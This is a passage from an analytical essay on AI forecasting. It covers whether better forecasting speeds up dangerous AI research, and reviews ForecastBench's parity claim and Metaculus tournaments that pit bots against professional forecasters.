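Wei Dai raised a different problem in a comment on an essay about AI advisers. Current training methods need far more data than people do, which holds AI back in philosophy and long-term strategy, where data and feedback are scarce. An obvious remedy would be to make AI learn as much from a few examples as a person can, but this would probably also improve almost everything else AI does, including the things that make it dangerous. Dai asked whether AI could reason well in fields with little data without a large increase in its general capabilities. If it could not, he asked how to stop the people working on the problem from succeeding before the world was ready, for example before anyone had solved alignment.

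The essay's author agreed that this was a real difficulty, but thought there were alternatives to more efficient learning. People could invest heavily in collecting data and feedback on good reasoning about vague questions, or build elaborate scaffolds around existing models. The author was enthusiastic about collecting data but had no examples ready, and thought scaffolds were less likely to improve the underlying models directly.

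One experiment suggests that collected data can greatly improve predictions of AI research results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put records of past experiments into the prompt of Claude Opus 5, without retraining it, and asked it to predict the results of new ones. For experiments on training a model to write code, just 34 records raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.48 to 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. In another setting, with 13 language models, the weakest model with records ranked new experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them.

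A collection of past policy decisions might do the same for a health ministry's adviser, and it would do little to improve anyone's hacking. But policy is harder to learn from records. The study's 2,653 experiments each had a clear score, and together they took the equivalent of almost twenty years on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. A ministry may have a few dozen comparable decisions to learn from, and nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out. Dai's dilemma therefore seems avoidable where people can gather good records, but much harder to avoid without them.

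### Predicting the results of AI research

Forecasting can also contribute directly to a dangerous capability, automated AI research. AI systems now propose experiments much faster than companies can run them, so a system that could predict the results would save computing power and speed up the research.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict which of two competing research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. They drew the pairs from conference papers. One pair, for example, might be two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that searched for relevant papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the model's training data ended,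 and the search program could not retrieve later papers. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea regardless of which one was listed first.

The system was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 with the same search program but no fine-tuning was right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as chance. In a smaller test on 600 pairs, search raised the score of the model without fine-tuning from 42% to 53% when the program summarised whole papers, but lowered it to 39% when the program used only abstracts. This gives some support to Branwen's claim that acting improves prediction, but fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. Fine-tuning also needed a strong model to start with, because the same process raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%.

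Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers in language processing, assigning five to each of five topics. On 45 difficult pairs, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the panels' majority votes on 22 (48.9%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked after the answers were known, raises the human score to 27. The system did clearly better than the panels on these questions, but the sample was small and its lead over the best individuals was only two pairs. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, which coin tosses would match or beat about 8% of the time.

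Later work suggests that the predictor can be small. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and gave it no access to search. On their own test pairs of research ideas from language processing, it scored 77%, against 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, both models scored about 46%. This is good evidence that forecasting skill can be narrow. A small model that only chooses between two descriptions is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, and it could do little harm by itself. But Mule and colleagues suggest using such models to train AI agents that do research, and those agents could be dangerous even if the predictor is not.

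Even moderately accurate predictions can make these agents more productive. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 could pick the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5% of the time. They built this kind of prediction into a research agent so it could discard unpromising programs without running them. The agent reached good solutions six times faster than a standard one, and its final results were 6% better. Wang and colleagues had an agent choose 24 experiments over several rounds. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it had records of earlier experiments to help it predict, and 11.6% larger when the records came from other research settings.

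The newest general-purpose models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 288 proposed changes would alter a program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that a predictor ranks highest gives on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, which is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest model. All five models underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace running the experiments.

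There is less evidence that AI companies can let such systems choose what research to do. In Kanke's study, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent had written down first. Kanke also cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

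### Does speeding up forecasting speed up AI?

According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the risk that work on useful applications will also bring advanced AI closer depends on the application. Automated negotiation tools, for example, are peripheral to AI research. They might speed it up by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but the net effect is likely to be very small. Other applications could have larger effects, for example if automating research in one field helps to automate it in another. For these, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the application sooner with the benefit of having more time to prepare for advanced AI.

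How much work on forecasting contributes to AI research depends on what the system predicts and how developers improve it. A system that predicts the results of AI experiments contributes directly, while one that predicts epidemics or ceasefires contributes little. Collecting records of past public health decisions would hardly help an AI company choose its next training run, but a way to learn from less data would help the company at least as much as it would help a health ministry.

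Forethought also warns that market forces or better technology can make this sort of investment redundant, so it favours applications that companies neglect. Policy advice is much more neglected than predicting AI experiments, which AI companies have strong reasons to work on themselves. Forethought also prefers general investments, such as high-quality datasets, to scaffolds for particular models, because those scaffolds can soon become obsolete.

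Forethought thinks that advancing a new way of building AI, such as Scientist AI, could speed up AI progress as a whole more than work on a single application would, so promoting one may be riskier. If Scientist AI turned out to be an excellent predictor, AI companies would presumably want to use it to choose their experiments too.

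## ForecastBench: AI systems against a superforecaster baseline

The claim that AI forecasting has matured is based largely on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than every AI system tested. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up, at least on the kinds of questions in the benchmark. But the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so the institute has to compare new AI forecasts with old human forecasts about different events.

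### How the benchmark works

Many earlier tests used questions whose answers were already known, so later information could leak into the forecasts. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench* by using only questions that nobody could answer when forecasts were due. One system tested on two past rounds of ForecastBench questions scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but *AI forecasting in 2026* treats such results as unreliable and calls for live contests.

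Software draws up a new set of questions every two weeks, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. It makes the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from public databases. Two examples from September 2025 are whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. A dataset question can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. They include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. A forecaster's overall score is the average of its scores on the two kinds of question.

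The software picks the questions ten days before forecasts are due. It then records the current price of each market question, which is the probability implied by people's bets or forecasts, and the current value of the statistic for each dataset question. AI teams get the questions only on the due date and have 24 hours to answer them, which is too little time for people to do the work by hand. On the main leaderboard, called the tournament, teams can use any tools and receive the recorded prices with the questions. A separate baseline leaderboard is for models without tools or prices. New systems join the rankings after 50 days, because it takes about that long for enough questions to resolve.

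For the human baseline, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer further questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median became the superforecasters' answer. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 500 members of the public.

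AI systems have since answered thousands of other questions, some easier and some harder, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions, it compares the forecaster's squared error with the market's. If the market gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.49. A system that forecast 40% has a squared error of 0.36, so it beat the market by 0.13. The institute averages these differences and adds a constant to return the result to the usual scale.

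Dataset questions have no market price to compare with, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. If an older AI system answered some of the same questions as the superforecasters and some of the same questions as a new system, the model can use its results to compare the new system with the superforecasters. This indirect comparison was already necessary in 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

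### The gap from 2024 to spring 2026

In the original study, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best AI result was 0.122, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with market prices in its prompt. Without the prices, the best model scored 0.136. Searching for news did not help.

The models did even worse on questions about pairs of events, such as whether a recession and a stock market record would both happen. The superforecasters had not answered these questions, so Karger and colleagues combined their forecasts for the separate events, assuming the events were unrelated. Although this assumption put the superforecasters at a disadvantage, they scored 0.076, against 0.130 for the best model (lower is better). This was a serious weakness for giving advice, because a minister's decision often depends on several events at once.

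*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public had dropped from second in the first ranking to 22nd. At the time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

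Outside teams could now enter as well. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these teams shared second place by January 2026. One was Elon Musk's xAI, which let a preview of its Grok 4.20 model search the web and run code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The other was Cassi, a forecasting company with a much more elaborate system. The superforecasters led both by 0.017, or about a year of AI progress at the recent rate.

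The gap was the same in March, when *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reported scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems. The superforecasters' score had changed since October although they had made no new forecasts, so scores from different dates are not directly comparable. The gap between two forecasters on the same date is more informative.

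Kučinskas and colleagues also introduced a new scale for the leaderboard, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as a proper scoring rule, then withdrew the claim. On a single question, the index is the probability given to what happened, so forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. This probably matters little on the leaderboard, because the institute averages the squared errors over many questions before taking the square root.

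### Were the projections right?

The institute projected the date of parity several times by extending the trend in AI scores in a straight line.

| Projection made | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
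| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the date in the first two projections and eight to ten months before the dates in the last two. All four intervals include July, but they are so wide that this is a weak test. The March projections were the most recent but the furthest off. The best AI score had stopped improving for a few months, and a straight line fitted to so few models can shift a lot after a short pause. The two-month difference between the March projections comes entirely from the choice of scale.

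The projections and the July announcement also used different standards for parity. In the projections, parity meant that the trend line met the superforecasters' score, while in the announcement it meant only that the difference was too small to detect, so the projections were probably less wrong than they look.

The institute's separate projections for dataset and market questions were fairly accurate. In January it projected that AI would match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August. AI matched them on dataset questions in May, and according to Dominus's reconstruction of the leaderboard, an AI system first passed them on market questions on 29 June.

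People expected AI to take longer to beat the ForecastBench superforecaster baseline. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected it to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those who gave early dates also doubted the result would mean much.

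### The July 2026 result

According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), the superforecasters still had the best overall score on 6 July, at 69.3 on the Brier Index, but several AI systems were within their margin of error. Lightning Rod had a commercial interest in this result because it sells a forecasting model, which was in fourth place with 67.7. Ten days later, the institute announced that AI had "likely" reached parity.

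Cassi had the best AI system. It split each question into smaller ones, wrote search queries, collected recent pages and discarded those that were irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then made forecasts from the remaining pages, and another model reviewed their reasoning and gave a final probability. In the January version, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 made the forecasts. On market questions, if the system's answer was far from the market price, a model reviewed the answer and could change it. This step alone improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap to the superforecasters at the time. By July, Cassi had kept the general design but improved how the system gathered and organised information.

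The institute tested whether luck could explain the superforecasters' lead over each of the leading systems. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a human lead at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These three values are too high to prove that the superforecasters are better, but they are not good evidence of parity either. The case for parity is much stronger for Cassi than for the other two companies.

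Real differences are also hard to detect because few of the superforecasters' forecasts on market questions can be scored yet. Only 57 of these questions had resolved by August 2026, as Dominus notes, and they determine half of the superforecasters' overall score. The other half comes from 521 results on dataset questions.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so apart from an anonymous entry. The institute considers this significant because market questions more often require judgment about unusual events, while dataset questions favor systems that can look up a lot of data. In August Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index, a difference well within the uncertainty.

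The AI lead looks broader on dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which includes only dataset questions and accepts a system after about ten days. Three entries from the company Torchcast were at the top. The institute expects many of the 17 to stay ahead. However, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard in March, and three of them had fallen below by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Some of the 17 will probably fall below too, though it would be surprising if nearly all of them did.

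### Is the comparison fair?

The superforecasting firm Good Judgment objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline still dates from July 2024. The institute lists this as a caveat and says the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Superforecasters' accuracy probably hasn't changed much in two years, though some may now use AI. The greater risk is that small errors build up as the institute links 2024 results to 2026 results through a series of intermediate models.

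Good Judgment also thinks the superforecasters were working well below their best in 2024. They did work together in the second half of the exercise, which was a group stage, but the exercise was short and an average of eight people answered each question. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who update their forecasts as news arrives and have others look for flaws in their reasoning. So AI has probably matched a loosely organised group of superforecasters, and a better organised one might still be ahead. Metaculus provides a check with fresh human forecasts, and Wilson reported that its bots and Pro Forecasters were almost level this summer.

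AI developers have also had two years to study the templates for dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters. The AI lead on these questions could therefore partly reflect practice. The institute plans to change the questions.

The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty to address the objection that humans and AI answered different questions. In its simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus looked for a remaining bias in the market scores. The average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a forecaster who got many such questions would have an advantage. Correcting for this improved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The adjustment therefore seems sound for market questions, but Dominus did no similar check for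 dataset questions, where the method relies more on intermediate models.

Some superforecasters in the institute's survey pointed out that new AI systems can enter every two weeks, so with enough attempts one will eventually pass the human score by luck. The institute accepts that luck affects the results, and waiting 50 days reduces its influence. One lucky entry would not explain why systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also came close, but luck could easily explain why Cassi is slightly ahead of the superforecasters on market questions rather than slightly behind.

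Another objection is that the comparison is too hard on AI. A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future?* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it compared a single model's forecast with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This was a good criticism of the October 2025 results, which came from plain models, but it applies much less to Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models. The objection also suggests that AI passed the typical individual superforecaster some time before it caught up with the group.

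Good Judgment's complaint about the questions themselves is harder to rebut with statistics. It says its own topics come from decision-makers, while ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can approach with a database of past goals. ForecastBench's questions all have yes-or-no answers, though the institute plans to add some that ask for a range of numbers. The AI systems also don't choose what to ask. When Good Judgment had AI systems write questions in its trials, they assumed data that didn't exist and missed the political context.

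### How much of the market score comes from copying?

Forecasters on the tournament leaderboard see a market price for every market question. These prices are usually quite accurate, so a system can do well by repeating them. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its answers were within half a percentage point of the price. Good Judgment says the institute's July post did not address whether the newer systems do the same.

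Dominus tried to measure this in August 2026 using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Someone who submitted the market price shown would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. In the institute's own runs, models without tools scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. When they were given the price, they scored 68.1, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

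A second test covered all 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. With so many tests, a few forecasters will look more accurate than the market by chance, and after Dominus corrected for this, none were significantly more accurate.

Dominus mistakenly writes that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown. The test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the questions where both were known, so a forecaster could have beaten the price it was shown and still be among the 442. A few forecasters might also have clearly beaten the older price if Dominus had tested them against it.

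Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that these figures need no correction because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less so for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score on largely the same questions.

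Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers have to judge the analysis on its content. The data and code are public, the copying score follows directly from the institute's formula, and Dominus checked the reasoning behind the scoring method with the institute. Apart from the mislabelled price, the main calculations look sound. The preprint *Beyond Brier* supports the idea that a forecaster's contribution beyond the price is hard to measure. Forecaster rankings based on a statistic meant to capture that contribution agreed poorly between different halves of the questions, with a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings based on Brier scores.

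Most of the systems on the leaderboard add nothing measurable to the market price, but copying the price does not explain the July result. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". A system that copied the newer price would score 72.26, more than three points below both the superforecasters and Cassi. Similarity to the price is also weak evidence of copying, because on half of the market questions the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any two good forecasters will give nearly the same answer.

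The use of prices matters more when applying the result to a health ministry's work. Most of the questions a ministry faces, such as whether a particular laboratory technique will become easy enough for amateurs, have no busy prediction market. Cassi's system drew part of its accuracy from the market price, at least in January, and the market scores do not show how well it or the superforecasters would do without one. The dataset questions are somewhat reassuring because AI matched the superforecasters on them without a market price, but those questions come with plenty of past data.

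The *Financial Times* saw a similar reliance on markets when it tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system did about as well as the market and cited market prices as a main source in its written explanations. Good Judgment, which describes the test, says its superforecasters were 100% sure of the September 2025 rate cut when the market was in the low 90s and the AI had at one point been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01, and one decision is not enough to show who has better judgment.

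### The next human baseline

The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July result as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. ForecastBench supports "equal" fairly well, but the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

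A new round could give superforecasters and current AI systems the same questions, so that comparing them would not require intermediate models. Good Judgment worries that the new human forecasts will also start to go out of date as soon as the round ends. It would prefer a continuous contest, with questions from real decision-makers and forecasters who can update their answers. Metaculus already does part of this by recruiting human forecasters for each new contest with its bots.

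## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at the same time, which avoids comparing forecasts made years apart. Its Pro Forecasters were well ahead of the best bots until mid-2025. In 2026 a team of bots almost caught up with a team of Pros, although most individual Pros still beat every individual bot that spring.

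The contests began in 2024 as AI Benchmarking, and Metaculus renamed them FutureEval in February 2026. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the main tournament repeats every four months and offers $50,000 in prizes. FutureEval also has a separate leaderboard, for which Metaculus gives general-purpose models a fixed set of instructions and scores them on most of the site's open questions.

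### How a season works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots competed between 7 January and 15 April. Outside developers entered 111 of them, and Metaculus ran the rest itself, mainly to compare language models. Metaculus posted 327 questions, cancelled 30 and scored 297. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Others asked for a number, such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April, or for a choice between several options, such as where March would rank among the warmest on record.

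A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten Pro Forecasters also answered about a third of the questions, which Metaculus picked roughly at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days, and neither group could see the other's forecasts. Both groups answered 99 of the scored questions.

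Metaculus chose the bot team by adding up each bot's scores on only the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. With 173 bots, a few will do very well on any set of 99 questions through luck, so choosing the team on the shared questions would have inflated its score in the comparison. Similarly, the Pros qualify through their past record.

Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one. On yes-or-no questions it takes the median, which limits the effect of a single extreme forecast. If five forecasters say 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 90%, the median is 30%, while the average is 40%. On multiple-choice questions it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible values, and Metaculus averages these distributions. It compares the two teams using the head-to-head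 score, which is negative when the bots were less accurate.

### From 20 points behind to almost level

The last column of the table translates each score into a yes-or-no question on which the Pros gave 60% to what actually happened.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
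| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | 60% |

The summer interval is an approximation calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for that season.

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001 for the lead. The bots showed no clear improvement over the four seasons. Metaculus points out that the confidence intervals are wide enough for the true gap to have been about 15 points throughout.

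There is no score for fall 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap had shrunk by almost 19 points. This change is about four times its standard error, so luck alone would be very unlikely to produce it. The bots gained only one more point between spring and summer (p = 0.784), which is no real evidence of further progress.

The bots had also come to agree with the Pros much more often. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for the second quarter of 2025, although the two contests had similar numbers of shared questions (99 and 93), because the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. This matters because a health ministry could hardly rely on a bot team that averaged close to zero by making terrible forecasts on some questions and brilliant ones on others.

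### Why a small gap is not a tie

In spring the one-sided p-value was 0.247, so the result would be unsurprising if the teams were equal. But it would be just as unsurprising if the Pros were two points better. The interval is more informative because it shows which gaps are plausible. When the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots' equivalent could plausibly have been anything from 57% to 61%.

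The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the bots about one point behind the professionals, give or take three.

A few more seasons are unlikely to show whether the Pros are better than the bots. If the Pros were 1.25 points better and scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 questions a season, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then. A more practical test would be to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole interval for the gap falls below that limit. With a limit of five points, the bots would have narrowly passed in spring and narrowly failed in summer. Those two results are weak evidence, though, because it is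 easy to pick a convenient limit after seeing the scores.

The teams' average scores in the spring were close, even though the Pros were more accurate than the bots on 64% of the shared questions, or about 63 of the 99. A fair coin would come up heads that often less than 1% of the time. But the bots tended to win by larger margins. The average is the fairer measure, because counting wins can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. Someone who says 20% will beat someone who says 30% whenever the event does not happen, which is 70% of the time, but the person who says 30% will have the better average score.

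The type of question may also matter. In spring, the bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions and trailed by about 2.8 on the other 72. Part of the numeric lead could come from how forecasters enter their answers. Bots send their forecasts directly to Metaculus's software, while people have to draw them on a screen. Some developers used this direct access to put all of a bot's probability on whole numbers, which raised its score without improving its predictions. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. It also warns against reading much into these comparisons, since they rest on few questions.

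### Teams and individuals

Metaculus also ranked the spring competitors individually on the shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and one other bot finished ahead of the last Pro. Wilson reports that in summer only four Pros beat every bot, and that Pros took six of the top ten places.

Individual bots were far down the spring ranking, even though the bot team scored almost as well as the Pros. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots, because it cancels out some of the errors that forecasters do not share. The top-ranked bot alone was 4.5 points behind the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots were about two points behind. The Pros probably gained less from being combined. They had already read one another's forecasts and arguments, so each Pro's individual score reflected some of the group's knowledge.

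Adding more bots to a team helps only if they are good. In spring, teams of 30 or more bots did clearly worse than the top ten, and in summer a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points.

The individual rankings are also less reliable than they look. GreeneiBot2 had an average peer score of 20.5 points per question (interval 14 to 27), and the best Pro averaged 25.3 (interval 19 to 32). Peer scores compare a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. Metaculus ranks competitors by their total score, so a bot that misses questions falls behind even if its forecasts are good. Preseen-Chestnut, one of two bots from the forecasting company Preseen, answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. Its average of 23.2 would have put it fifth, although with so few questions the margin of error was 12 points either way. The larger field may explain some of the bots'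 rise in the summer ranking.

Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, and it is probably also the better guide to what AI can offer an institution. A ministry could run ten bots on every question and take the median much more easily than it could keep ten Pros available. But a single forecasting product would be closer to an individual bot, and in spring nearly every Pro did better than all of the individual bots.

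### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. Metaculus (2026) posts new questions for it every week and offers $5,000 in prizes. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran.

People finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and a Preseen bot finished third. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, which Metaculus ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd against 1,130 people. That put it in the top 3%, but most of those people answered too few questions to build up a high total. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, in the lower half.

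The bots were doing better in the summer Cup on 20 August, when the contest was still under way, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, and then two more bots. Five of the top ten were bots. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup.

A 40-point lead was not safe, however. The developer of a bot in another Metaculus tournament found that it had lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake over units. Luck also has a large effect on a whole season. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again when *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* appeared in July, and Preseen-Chestnut was down in 40th. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has a reason to play up its success, but still describes Cup placings as "more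 like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

Alexander cites a 16 September article in *The Economist* to support his claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance in the Cup. The wording in the article's own link is more modest, that AI "now beats some of the best human forecasters", and fits the August standings better. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint in Jutarnji list, says in its introduction that the key question is whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. The Cup is a poor test of this because fifty questions are too few to distinguish a forecaster close to such a limit from one who was lucky.

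Bots may already be ahead in finance. A Preseen bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions. In July, Alexander's best guess was that the top bots were very slightly better than the top humans in finance and very slightly worse at everything else, but he thought the two groups were too close to separate clearly.

### How fair is the contest, and to whom?

The Pros had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes, but so little time is probably less of a disadvantage for a bot than for a human. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of his research and analysis in half an hour. The bots also forecast just before the deadline, so they could always use the latest news, while a Pro who answered on the first day had to come back and update. But the Pros had time to argue with one another and correct mistakes, and it is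 hard to say which side benefited more.

*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use AI too. The contests therefore do not compare bots with unaided people. If most of the Pros relied on AI for research, a near-tie would mean that human judgment added little to what the best bots could do alone, at least on these questions. The bots' results would also be more impressive, since unaided Pros would presumably have done worse.

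The bot team may also have been weaker than the best AI systems available. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring. A bot from the company FutureSearch had an average score good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. That average may have been luck, but the contest doesn't capture everything a well-funded company could do.

The more serious limitation is that every question resolves within a few months, which, as Good Judgment notes, limits what anyone can conclude. A ministry might want to know whether amateurs will be able to make a dangerous pathogen within two years, but no FutureEval season is long enough to test such a forecast. Good Judgment also pointed out in July that the Pros had beaten the bots by a large margin in every quarterly contest. That was true of the results available then, but Metaculus published the much closer spring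 result in September.

### How this compares with the claim of parity

FutureEval broadly supports the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion that AI has probably reached parity on ForecastBench. FutureEval's evidence is better in one respect, because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions at the same time and the bots could not copy the Pros' forecasts. The two contests used different questions and different human experts, and the best AI came close to the best people in both, so a flaw in either contest is less likely to explain the result.

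The Pros have finished ahead of the bots in all six seasons, but their last two leads were so small that they are only weak evidence that the Pros are better. If the teams were equally good, the Pros would finish ahead twice in a row a quarter of the time.

The individual results are a better reason for caution. Cassi, the company with the best AI system on ForecastBench in July, had the fourth-best bot on the shared questions in spring, and all ten Pros finished above it. Cassi may have improved its system before July, and its bot trailed the lower-ranked Pros by well within the margin of error. Still, the claim of parity with the Pros is better supported for a team of good bots than for any one of them.

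In May, the best general-purpose model trailed the Pros by about 16 points on FutureEval's model leaderboard. If the trend continued in a straight line, a model with simple instructions would overtake the Pros in June 2027. Alexander expects such models to match top humans by the end of 2026. The June 2027 projection could well be too late, since similar projections for ForecastBench gave dates later than the announcement of parity.

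The date when AI forecasting matured therefore depends on whether the ministry would use a team of bots or a single bot. For a team answering questions a few months ahead, it was probably between the second quarter of 2025, when the team was 20 points behind the Pros, and early 2026. A single bot first finished above most of the Pros in summer 2026. Dangerous capabilities that appeared in late 2025 could have come after a team's forecasts were useful but before any single bot was as good.

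## How far forecasting can be improved apart from general capability

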